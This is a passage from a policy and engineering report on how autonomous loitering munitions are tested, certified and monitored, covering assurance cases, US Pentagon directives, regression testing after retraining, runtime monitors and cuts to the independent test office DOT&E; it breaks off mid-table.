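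The United States relies on testing and limits on use. Its 2023 directive requires realistic tests, and it requires weapons to keep their attacks within the time and area the commander intends, or else stop or seek further instructions. That year, the United States and six allies proposed draft articles to the UN group that combined prohibitions based on existing law with similar measures. Some states also resist new duties. In a 2026 UN transcript, Türkiye accepts the group's final report on the understanding that its elements create no new legal obligations.

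The best argument for this position is that the law has never required certainty about each shot. A commander who orders an artillery barrage can know how the shells will scatter well enough to judge the attack, even though he doesn't know which building each will hit. Testers could give him similar knowledge about an autonomous munition limited to one type of target vehicle, a small area and a short time. If it made fewer mistakes than the artillery he would otherwise use, banning it would put more civilians at risk.

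The two sides agree on more than this contrast suggests. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomes the group's draft elements as reflecting areas of convergence. The ICRC also accepts that some autonomous weapons could remain in use under restrictions. If tests and a narrow operating envelope made a weapon's effects predictable, it would no longer be one of the unpredictable weapons that the ICRC wants to ban.

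The United States and the ICRC disagree about how exact the prediction has to be and whether the limits will hold in war. The American case is stronger for the munition over a closed stretch of desert, and the ICRC's is stronger over a town, where tests cannot cover enough of what the camera will record and the commander cannot foresee enough of it. The Patriot cases support part of each argument. Testing did find the misclassification, so better use of the results might have prevented the deaths. But the rules of engagement and the human crew were supposed to contain such errors and did not.

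A separate objection to autonomous weapons that target people is that they reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", in the words of an ICRC expert quoted by JURIST. Better test results cannot answer this objection, because it would apply even to a weapon that never attacked the wrong person.

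## Combining the evidence, approving the weapon and retesting it after changes

The buyer of the loitering munition now has results from ordinary flights, searches, a simulator, a red team, paired tests and crew trials. These results measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Engineers combine such results in an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

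### How an assurance case works

The case starts with the claim that the buyer has to believe before fielding the weapon. A usable claim names a version, a use and its limits, because "the munition is safe" is too vague to test. For example, the claim could be that when a trained crew releases version 7 in daylight over a closed stretch of desert, for up to one hour, the risk of unintended engagements is acceptable.

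Sub-claims define "acceptable." One might be that the munition attacks the wrong thing in fewer than 1 percent of ordinary flights, and another that an enemy can't easily make it do so. Each sub-claim needs evidence and a list of the assumptions behind that evidence. The writers also have to explain why the sub-claims together establish the top claim. This step is easy to skip, and without it they can miss an omission. For example, a case that covered the classifier and the crew but not the ground station might look complete, even though an intruder could change the list of targets there.

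The writers then list the doubts that could defeat each sub-claim. Suppose the evidence for the 1 percent claim is 299 flights without a wrong attack. A later flight in which the munition dives on a tractor would count directly against the claim. The evidence itself might be wrong, for example if some of the flights used version 6. Or the records might be accurate but not enough to support the claim, for example if all 299 flights passed over the same ten arrangements of vehicles.

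Combining claims also reduces confidence. If six statistical results each have 95 percent confidence, the buyer is guaranteed only 70 percent confidence in all six together. Testers can make up for this with more trials, but no formula covers doubts about whether the trials are representative or whether sub-claims are missing, so someone has to judge those.

A persuasive case can still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case (an assurance case about safety) had missed the danger. It also found that many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. To guard against this, the buyer can ask people outside the programme to write the list of doubts before they know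 the results. The maker then has to answer each doubt, or the buyer has to accept it in writing.

### A complete case for the munition

All the numbers in this table are invented. A test regime for a weapon like this one needs every row, because good results in one row can't make up for a missing one.

| Claim | Test | Pass criterion | Tester | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fuze works | Lot sampling | At most 1 dud in 80 | Maker, with the buyer's inspectors drawing the sample | Performance in conditions unlike the test |
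| The munition recognises listed vehicles | Developmental trials | At least 95% recognised at 2 km | Buyer's engineers | Damaged or altered vehicles |
| It rarely attacks the wrong thing in ordinary use | Operational trials without warheads | No wrong attack in 299 independent flights | Military crews, under an independent test office | Rates below 1%; situations missing from the sample |
| No rare combination of conditions often causes a wrong attack | Edge-case search, then flights | No failure in 20,000 simulations by a search that found 17 of 20 planted faults | Team independent of the maker | Factors nobody listed |
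| The simulator predicts the results that depend on it | Matched live and simulated flights | Within 5 points for recognition and 0.05 for truck scores | Team that didn't build the simulator | Rare extreme scores; civilian behaviour |
| An enemy can't easily cause wrong attacks | Adversarial tests | Best attack works in under 15% of flights; no break-in within 90 person-days | Red team new to the weapon | Attacks nobody tried |
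| The munition responds to the vehicle, not the background | Counterfactual tests in pairs | False-change and missed-change rates both under 5% | Team using scenes the maker hasn't seen | Cues nobody changed |
| Crews can stop its mistakes | Crew trials with planted errors | Crews stop 75% of wrong dives and abort under 5% of correct ones | Independent test office, with ordinary crews | Crews that are exhausted or under fire |
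| It keeps to its area and time limits | Flights with jamming and false signals | No breach in 299 flights | Electronic-warfare specialists | New kinds of interference |
| Its use within these limits is lawful | Weapons review | Written approval that states the limits | The state's lawyers | The commander's judgement in each attack |
| Delivered munitions carry the tested version | Comparison of software records | Every munition matches | Buyer's inspectors | Changes after delivery |

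The munition doesn't yet satisfy this case. Crews stopped only half of its wrong dives, and it attacked 30 percent of civilian lorries on churned ground. The buyer might accept the second result if the munition is used only over a desert with no civilian lorries. However, when testers sent false position signals, the munition left its permitted area in 3 of 30 flights, so the true rate could be as high as 24 percent. The results of the ordinary trials, the search and the paired tests all depend on the munition staying in the desert, so this failure weakens those three rows too. The red team also changed the list of targets in only 11 person-days, and limits on terrain or daylight wouldn't help with that.

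### What the American rules require

In the 2012 first version of its directive on autonomy, the US Department of Defense called for testing and training to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. In the 2023 version, it asks instead for measures that "provide sufficient confidence", although the testing section still begins its list of requirements with "to ensure".

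The newer wording is more realistic, since no finite number of trials can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a future war. But the directive doesn't quantify sufficient confidence. It ties the standard to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, and defines minimising failures as reducing such engagements "to acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. It leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to work that the under secretary for research and engineering oversees. Two programmes could therefore set very different pass criteria for similar weapons and both claim to comply.

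Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Before fielding, two of them and a different third official must approve it. At this second review, the officials verify, among other things, that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Some weapons are exempt from senior review, such as semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. These weapons must still go through the directive's tests.

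The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, so a buyer could try to classify the loitering munition as semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a difficult example. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which counts as a specific target group that an operator has selected. The tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, the operator's selection covers much less of what the drones do next. Testing should include a scattered formation however the weapon is classified.

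The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers the approvals and the checks that go with them. The separate section that requires testing still applies, but the waiver removes the review at which three senior officials would have asked to see the results. Congress must now receive notice of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

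The directive clearly requires only one of the three kinds of test that go beyond conformance, adversarial testing. It requires repeated cyber tests and confidence that the weapon works against adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". For edge cases, it requires an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour but doesn't prescribe a method for finding them. It doesn't mention counterfactual tests.

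*DoD Manual 5000.101*, which the Department of Defense published in December 2024, turns the directive's general duties into procedures for operational and live-fire testing. It requires adversarial tests in live-fire evaluation. For edge cases, the independent test data must include examples unlike the training data, and test plans must account for conditions that could push the system outside its expected bounds. The methods it lists as suitable include combinatorial testing and differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar programs.

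The manual also suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data, and how closely they match the conditions of use. If the munition's training and test pictures both came from military ranges, the first measure should show that the test was too easy. The measures work only if they capture the difference that matters, and a general measure of similarity might not detect the churned earth.

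Neither the directive nor the manual explicitly requires counterfactual tests. The manual's requirement to evaluate how well people can interpret the software's decisions could lead testers to run some, but a weapons programme could also meet it by displaying unreliable attention scores. The lack of an explicit requirement for counterfactual tests is the clearest gap in the two documents, because software that relies on the wrong cue can do well in every ordinary trial.

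The department's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing recommends boundary searches and repeated adversarial tests but does not require them, so a programme manager who is short of time can leave them out without a waiver.

### Other countries' standards

The United Kingdom's equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI. Version 1.1, from November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. NATO's principles, revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

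Testers have to turn all three phrases into something they can measure, such as the share of wrong dives that crews stop in time. The word "appropriate" sensibly lets the requirement vary with the weapon, since a ship's defensive gun and a munition over farmland need different supervision. But it also means that two allies with almost the same wording and the same munition could disagree about whether a crew that stops half of the munition's wrong dives is good enough.

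### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline fell in early September. By early December no new version appeared to have been published, although the department could have issued one with little notice. The manual takes part of its authority from the directive, so a new directive may lead to changes in the manual too.

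Michael Horowitz, who worked on the current directive as a Pentagon official, is not very worried about a rewrite. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he says he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Soldiers have a strong interest in weapons that work, but the Army had the same interest when it left some of Patriot's known faults uncorrected. A written requirement to act on test results would have addressed that problem better than goodwill did.

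Congress may put some of these rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included them in its draft defence bill for 2027, finished in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law and set criteria for testing. DOT&E, the operational test office, which faces deep budget cuts, would have to ensure that weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. Weapons would have to record the data and logic they use to select targets. The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

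In mid-2026 this was still one committee's text. The full Senate and the House would have to agree to it before it became binding, and they often change or remove provisions. If the testing provisions survive, the main difference will be that the Pentagon can no longer drop them by rewriting its own directive.

### Which changes void earlier evidence

Under the directive, an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval. Most of these can change while the weapon itself stays the same. For example, the approval may no longer cover an unmodified munition if the enemy starts using a decoy that the reviewers never considered.

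The directive requires a new review only when the difference is substantial, but doesn't say how to measure that. Smaller changes still need testing to check that they haven't degraded critical safety features. Testers must also check whether a change has added an operating state, a mode such as searching, diving or waiting for an order. The repair that made the munition take a second look before diving added one. If a change affects how the weapon moves between states, testers may have to repeat operational testing of the whole system.

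An assurance case helps testers decide what to repeat, because it records which evidence depends on which part of the weapon.

| Change | Evidence to repeat | Evidence that can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| New battery supplier | Battery sampling, flight time, area and time limits | Fuze and recognition results |
| New display at the control station | Crew trials, attempts to break in | Fuze and recognition results |
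| Retrained classifier | All trials that involve recognition, including the red team's and the crews' | Fuze and airframe results |
| New enemy decoy | Adversarial tests, crew trials with the decoy | Fuze results, attempts to break in |
| Move from desert to farmland | Recognition, ordinary trials, search, simulator checks, paired tests, weapons review | Fuze results in similar weather |

Three of these rows include crew trials, which programmes can easily forget. A retrained classifier makes different mistakes, and crews may find them harder to notice even if there are fewer.

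Retraining needs particular care because, according to the manual, the same training data can produce different models on different runs. Two classifiers with the same design, data and accuracy may therefore fail in different scenes. Testers also have to recheck a model after engineers compress it to fit a smaller computer, because the compressed version is the one that will choose targets. Compression introduces small numerical differences, which may matter most for objects that already score close to the threshold at which the weapon dives.

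### Choosing regression tests

Regression tests repeat earlier tests to check that a change hasn't broken something that worked. In ordinary software, engineers can pick the tests that run the altered lines of code. Retraining can shift every weight in a network slightly, so testers must choose tests by risk instead. They replay every scene in which an earlier version failed, add scenes near the boundaries where its behaviour changes, and draw a random sample of the scenes it handled well. They also need scenes that the maker hasn't seen.

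Before testers accept a new version because it makes fewer mistakes in total, they should go through the scenes that only the new version gets wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old version makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 recorded scenes and the new one makes 90. The new version has corrected 60 of the old mistakes but made 50 new ones, and 40 of those are attacks on ambulances.

Frequent updates can also make a strict test easier to pass, because each new version gives the maker another attempt. Suppose the test requires 299 flights without attacking the wrong thing. A munition that does so in 1 percent of flights has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the maker submits 20 equally bad versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The buyer can limit the number of attempts or make the test harder after each failure. The report on the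 version that passes should list all the versions that failed.

Under the manual, testers should automate regression tests as far as possible, which makes it practical to replay thousands of scenes after each update. Automation also carries risks now that AI programs write some of the code and tests. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes Pentagon rules in force since September 2026, under which a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and AI-generated tests need the same kind of review as handwritten code. Reviewing the tests is sensible because an AI program that misinterprets a rule might write faulty code and then a test that accepts the fault.

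The same rules require teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If one of those models later turns out to have made a particular kind of mistake, testers can find the weapons it may have affected.

According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026, also requires the services to use one another's existing test results to speed up approvals. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth reissued the memo in November, so some details may have changed.

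For a gun or a jammer, this rule saves time with little downside, because an engineer can usually predict the effect of a new part. Retraining a classifier has much less predictable effects. If testers have to show that a change creates new risk before they may test it, they need the test's result to get permission to run it. A better rule for learned software would treat any change to the model as material until a fixed set of regression tests shows otherwise.

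### Runtime monitors

Some conditions will remain untested, so the maker can add a runtime monitor, a separate component that tracks the weapon in use and stops or limits it when it crosses set bounds. The monitor should be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. Before launch, it can check that the sun's height and the release area are within the operating envelope. In flight, it can track position and time, and before a dive it can measure how closely the camera image resembles the test images. If the munition crosses a bound, the monitor can block the dive, prompt the operator for a decision or send the munition to a safe place to crash.

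A monitor makes the assurance case easier to prove because testers can check directly whether it stops the munition from attacking outside its envelope, rather than relying on the commander to keep the munition within it. The directive's rule on time and area limits already suggests such a monitor, and the manual also supports automatic disengagement and going back to an earlier version or a safer mode when performance is poor.

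A position limit works only if the position data is accurate. If false signals mislead the navigation system, a monitor that uses the same signals will also wrongly place the munition over the desert. Giving the monitor a second source of position data, such as matching the ground below with a stored map, would make it harder to mislead both systems at once. Testers then need to check that the two sources don't fail in the same conditions, such as over featureless sand.

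Recognising unfamiliar pictures is harder. As an invented example, suppose that one flight in 100 meets conditions unlike any in the tests, and that the monitor stops 90 percent of those flights but also 5 percent of ordinary ones. In 1,000 flights, it stops nine of the ten unfamiliar ones and about 50 ordinary ones, so only about 15 percent of its interventions are justified. A crew that loses 50 munitions to false alarms will be tempted to switch the monitor off. The buyer should decide in advance who may switch it off, and make sure the monitor records when someone does.

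Such a monitor also gives little protection against a good decoy, which looks familiar because the enemy designed it to resemble a tank. The enemy may be able to trigger the monitor deliberately, as with any fail-safe.

The stop itself can come too late or cause harm. In the last three seconds of a dive the munition is too low to pull up, so a monitor that detects a mistake then can do nothing except perhaps disarm the warhead. Tests of the X-62A showed a smaller version of this problem when the aircraft briefly exceeded a limit that a monitor was enforcing. A munition that breaks off its attack over a town may also come down in the town. Testers should measure the whole sequence, from the crossing of the bound to where the munition lands.

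Going back to an earlier version is safer when that version has a sound test record and the enemy hasn't adapted to it. If the maker replaced version 6 because it attacked recovery trucks, switching back brings that fault back. The buyer needs current evidence for the fallback version as well as for the main one.

### Feeding incidents back

Using the weapon in war produces evidence that no test can, because the situations are real. After every suspected wrong attack or near miss by the munition, investigators should recover the records and reconstruct the scene. Testers should then add variations of the scene to the regression set, and the owners of the assurance case should decide which claims the incident weakens. One attack on an ambulance might disprove the claim that the munition ignores ambulances but not affect the claims about its fuze.

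Near misses are valuable because they happen more often than completed wrong attacks and leave the munition intact. If an operator aborts a dive on a bus, the munition can fly on and transmit its records. An armed force that records only completed wrong attacks will therefore learn more slowly and from worse data.

Incident counts can understate the rate of wrong attacks when investigators can't examine every attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an army flies 2,000 munitions, and investigators can examine the wreckage of only 500 attacks, of which they confirm that four were wrong. The observed rate is 0.8 percent, because the four should be divided by the 500 attacks examined. Dividing by all 2,000 munitions would give 0.2 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could be as high as 1.8 percent, which is too high to support the claim that it is below 1 percent. This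 estimate also assumes that the 500 sites were typical, but investigators can seldom reach sites behind enemy lines, where most of the mistakes may happen.

The proposed Senate repository would collect incidents across programmes, so that the makers of one munition could learn from mistakes made by another that uses the same camera or training data. To calculate incident rates, it would also need to record how many flights took place and in what conditions. Otherwise, a weapon that an army seldom uses could look safer than one it uses every day, simply because it has had fewer incidents.

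Monitoring after fielding isn't yet routine. In October 2026, GAO reported on a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and other tools. Three of the 10 didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and 10 responses can't show how common the problem is. But a programme needs to plan monitoring early, because engineers can't recover data that the weapon wasn't designed to record.

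The manual requires programme managers to set criteria for when a fielded system needs more testing. Those criteria should be specific. For the munition, the buyer could suspend flights after any attack on a medical vehicle and order new adversarial tests when crews report an unfamiliar decoy. Without such rules, commanders would have to argue for a suspension during a battle, when they most want the weapon.

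### One-time certification or staged approval

Under one-time certification, the buyer completes the tests, approves the weapon for its full intended use and reviews that approval only if something important changes. This works well for a fuze. Everyone knows what the approval covers, makers can plan production, and officials don't have to keep renewing it. It also prevents a programme from presenting a half-tested weapon as a temporary measure.

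If a weapon with learned software had to be approved for every use at once, the buyer would have to wait for evidence about every terrain and every likely enemy tactic, and some of that evidence would be out of date before the rest arrived. Staged approval permits a narrow use first and wider uses later. A hypothetical plan for the munition might look like this:

| Stage | Permitted use | New evidence needed first | Approval lasts |
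|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed desert, daylight, one munition per operator | The complete assurance case for these conditions | 6 months |
| 2 | The same desert, up to five munitions per operator | Crew trials with five munitions; trials of shared errors | 6 months |
| 3 | Farmland after civilians have left | Ordinary trials, searches and paired tests over farmland; red team with local decoys | 3 months |
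| 4 | Farmland with civilians present | Evidence about civilian behaviour that tests may be unable to supply | No approval planned |

The weakness of such plans is that buyers can mistake success in one stage for evidence about the next. After 500 independent desert flights without a failure, the buyer can claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate there is below 0.6 percent. The flights give no comparable bound for farmland, where tractors and churned earth are common. The buyer can reuse their evidence that the fuze, the battery and the abort link work in service, but each stage otherwise needs evidence from its own conditions.

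Temporary approvals also tend to become permanent, because officials will usually renew an approval rather than take a weapon away from soldiers. An expiry date helps only if the weapon is withdrawn when the approval expires, and if renewal requires new evidence.

The counter-drone memo moves American policy towards staged approval. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while they complete the longer-term paperwork. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and a refusal requires a signed explanation. This is reasonable for defences against drones, because a base may otherwise have no protection. The case for it is weaker for the loitering munition, because a commander waiting for it can often use artillery or a guided missile instead, or not attack. A buyer who adopts the memo's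 approach for such a munition should also require a signed explanation for approvals, listing the untested conditions.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the Pentagon also plans to let "competitions, exercises and combat performance" decide which systems to expand under Project Agincourt, its 2026 initiative to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. Combat is the most realistic test, and it exposes weapons that only work on a range. But crews can count destroyed tanks much more easily than wrongly attacked tractors. If the Pentagon expands the systems with the most confirmed hits, it may favour a munition that attacks too readily. People near the target would also bear the risk of the experiment without having agreed to it.

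Staged approval is still the better choice for weapons with learned software, provided that each stage has its own assurance case and a real expiry date. One-time certification depends on a stable weapon, a stable enemy and a known environment. A ship's defensive gun with a fixed rule may come close to meeting those conditions. The loitering munition won't, because the maker keeps retraining it and the enemy keeps building new decoys. Under staged approval, the army must stop using the munition if nobody can produce current evidence for it, whereas a one-time certificate stays valid until someone with the authority to withdraw it notices a problem.

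## Who runs the tests and how much delay they may cause

Staged approval works only if somebody is prepared to refuse the next stage. Four groups could test the loitering munition and advise on whether to approve that stage: its maker, the programme office that buys it, the soldiers who will use it and an independent test office.

| Tester | What it knows best | What it gains from a pass | What it can stop |
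|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | The design, the training data and the faults found so far | Payment and further orders | Delivery of a version it thinks is bad |
| Buying programme | The contract, the budget and the reported results | A programme that stays on schedule and keeps its funding | Acceptance and payment |
| Military users | The terrain, the tactics and what tired crews do | A weapon they have been waiting for | Little directly, because their commanders decide |
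| Independent office | How similar weapons have failed | Nothing | Inadequate test plans and, for major weapons, the move to full production until it has reported |

The maker has to do most of the early testing, because it can start repairing a fault the day after finding it. But the maker loses money when a test fails, so its results are weaker evidence for the buyer. Even in a simple lot test, the maker of the TOW missile did not pick its samples at random.

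The manager of the buying programme answers for a budget and a schedule, and a failed test threatens both, even though the programme doesn't profit from a sale. Soldiers' lives depend on the weapon, which may make them better judges, but the military personnel who do the testing "ultimately answer to the service", as Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* The service's leaders may want the weapon fielded quickly. Soldiers also feel the effects of only some failures, such as a munition missing the tanks that threaten them. If it dives on a tractor 10 kilometres away, it mostly endangers other people.

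An independent office gains nothing by passing a weapon, but it also has little reason to avoid delay. If Congress blames it for the faults it misses and never for weapons that arrive late, it will tend to ask for one more trial. It also knows less about the munition than the other three and depends on them for data. It would probably be best for the maker and the users to fly most of the trials, while the independent office sets the pass criteria, keeps some test scenes secret and writes the final assessment. In the American system, which is roughly similar, the armed services run the operational tests, and an independent office approves the plans and reports on the results.

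### Why Congress created an independent office

That office is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from POGO, a watchdog group that opposes the recent cuts, traces the office's origin to years of weapon failures, including the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and the M16 rifle. According to Responsible Statecraft, the M16 went to Vietnam with known jamming and ammunition problems, which testing had left unresolved in the rush to arm the troops. Patriot also went to war with a known fault.

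The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create DOT&E, according to a letter to the Pentagon from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The office reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, so a service can't keep a bad result to itself. A major weapon normally can't go into full-rate production until DOT&E has reported on its operational tests. The office can't veto production, and its influence comes mostly from Congress being able to read the report before paying. According to Military Times, Congress also made the office responsible for live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier.

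### The cuts since 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut most of its staff. He wrote that it performed "redundant, nonessential" functions and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, though the office later regained some.

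| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The figures for each unit come from a table attached to GAO's report. The table's rows for May 2025 add up to only 89, perhaps because it leaves out divisions that the reorganisation abolished. The land warfare unit, which would probably oversee a munition like the invented one, has recovered least.

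DOT&E also oversees fewer weapons. Its list held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in one year. Some programmes left because they had finished testing, merged or lost their funding, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. POGO, which counts 99 removals instead of 92, notes that they include the Army's new rifle. Its removal is odd because the office was created partly in response to the M16. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised post has risen from about two to nearly four.

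The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more work, some of it in fields they didn't know well. Military Times mentions gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which is needed to judge the munition's flights with jamming and false position signals. The reorganisation also removed the senior civilian deputies, who had roughly the standing of a two-star general. The office has no veto, so it needs people whom generals will listen to.

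The staff say the cuts make it more likely that weapons will reach soldiers with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times cautions that no such case has been confirmed, and the staff have an interest in the size of their office. But the lack of confirmed cases isn't very reassuring, since the cuts removed many of the people who would have documented them.

Weapons that the services want quickly get the least oversight. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a route that lets a programme skip some of the usual steps, and in February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on it. Its staff fear that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, though they did not describe a proven case. A service might well use it to buy a cheap, urgently wanted munition with a learned classifier, which is the kind of weapon that most needs an outside tester.

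### The withdrawn reports

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website, according to POGO. Readers now officially need a military access card. The Pentagon's stated reason is that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American weapons. In mid-August, many of the files were still available to anyone who knew their web addresses.

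The law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report. POGO argues that another law requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website, and that a desire for tighter security doesn't override either law.

The Pentagon's reason is more plausible for autonomous weapons than for rifles. An enemy who reads that the munition attacks trucks with lowered cranes in low sun could use such trucks as decoys. But foreign intelligence services have had up to 25 years to copy the old reports, so removing the links now mostly inconveniences journalists, voters and researchers. For new weapons, the office could publish the kinds of test it required, the number of independent trials and whether the weapon passed, while keeping the exact conditions of each failure secret.

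### The case for speed

In November 2025, Hegseth gave the reasoning for faster fielding: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance of buying a weapon that turns out to be flawed, and operational risk is the danger to troops who have to fight without it. On this view, a tester who asks for three more months may cause deaths, and nobody will hold an inquiry into that decision.

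Supporters of speed add that threats change faster than the Pentagon tests weapons. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesman for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force as saying it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". After two years of testing, a defence may work only against drones that the enemy no longer uses.

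They also regard combat as the most realistic test, because no test range has a real enemy, real fear or real jamming. Project Agincourt is to take combat performance into account when choosing which systems to expand. Its main task, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, is to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command with initial capability by 1 October 2027. The memo also sets dates for guidance on robotics careers, talks with Congress about buying powers and the choice of a commander. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing, although the memo is only one page long and may leave that to others.

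Ukraine has gone further in using the front as a test range. Its drone units upload video of their hits, and when officials confirm them, the units earn points they can exchange for more drones. In 2025 Brave1, the government's defence technology body, began inviting foreign makers to send weapons for soldiers to try at the front and report on. A maker can learn within days that enemy jamming defeats its radio link, which tests on a peacetime range might never have revealed.

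### What combat results leave out

Combat results can hide an important difference between two weapons because crews can count hits more easily than mistakes. In an invented example, an army flies 100 each of two munitions. Crews film the targets they expect to hit, so video confirms 90 percent of the hits on tanks but only 10 percent of the wrong attacks.

| | Cautious munition | Eager munition |
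|---|---|---|
| Tanks hit | 60 | 70 |
| Tank hits confirmed | 54 | 63 |
| Wrong attacks | 1 | 9 |
| Wrong attacks confirmed, on average | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An army that relied on confirmed figures would choose the munition that attacks more readily, which has nine more confirmed hits and probably no more than one confirmed mistake. It would not know that it was accepting eight more wrong attacks to hit ten more tanks. A points scheme can make this worse, because it gives units a reason to submit every hit but not mistaken attacks, such as a dive on a tractor.

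If every munition transmitted its camera images from launch, people outside the unit could review a random sample of all flights instead of the ones crews chose to submit. Jamming would still interrupt some transmissions, and those flights may be the ones that went wrong. Combat results also arrive only after the buyer has decided to use the weapon, so they can support wider use but not the first use.

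### Cutting the wait or cutting the test

Testing and waiting for signatures both delay a weapon's delivery to soldiers. The counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 mostly tries to shorten the wait for signatures. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the official release, lists the memorandum's measures, none of which removes flights from a test plan. The Pentagon is to create a single process for clearing tested systems to operate, which should take days or weeks instead of months, and to look for ways to approve radio frequencies faster. Every approval barrier gets an owner and a timeline. If an approver doesn't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

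The memorandum also speeds up legal reviews, which should generally take no more than ten days after the lawyers receive the necessary information. That is very short for a weapon with a learned classifier, but lawyers can still insist on receiving error rates for each type of object and condition before the ten days begin. If they accept the maker's summary instead, they will finish on time but know much less about the weapon.

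The memorandum's rule on reusing test results can save a lot of work. If three services each needed 299 clean flights of the same munition, they would fly 897 between them, but one shared set of 299 would be enough if all three used the same version in the same conditions. If it later emerged that 100 of those flights had used an older version, the other 199 would support a failure rate below 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent. Common methods make sharing easier, and the counter-drone task force published standard guidelines for such tests in 2026, according to the Department of War's *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria to Inform Future Demonstrations*. (Department of War is the Pentagon's newer name.)

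In the official release, the ban on repeating a safety review applies only to the same "system, configuration and use case". If the software version is part of the configuration, a retrained classifier can be reviewed again before anyone has shown that it creates a new risk. The services should state in writing that the configuration includes the software version, because programme managers in a hurry could otherwise claim that the configuration hasn't changed if the hardware hasn't.

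The arrangement is weaker on independence. The task force coordinates the safety reviews and stores the shared hazard assessments. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* puts the task force's missions and funding under the manager who oversees the Pentagon's drone and counter-drone investments. The people responsible for delivering the equipment therefore also coordinate the reviews that could hold it up. Vincent reports that the corrected November version requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". This requirement is useful when an official has left a request unread, but it also puts pressure on a tester who has found a fault.

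Once the waiting is gone, the buyer still has to decide how long to test. If testers fly the invented munition ten times a day, without a wrong attack and in independent situations, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95 percent confidence falls like this:

| Days of flying | Clean flights | Upper bound on wrong attacks |
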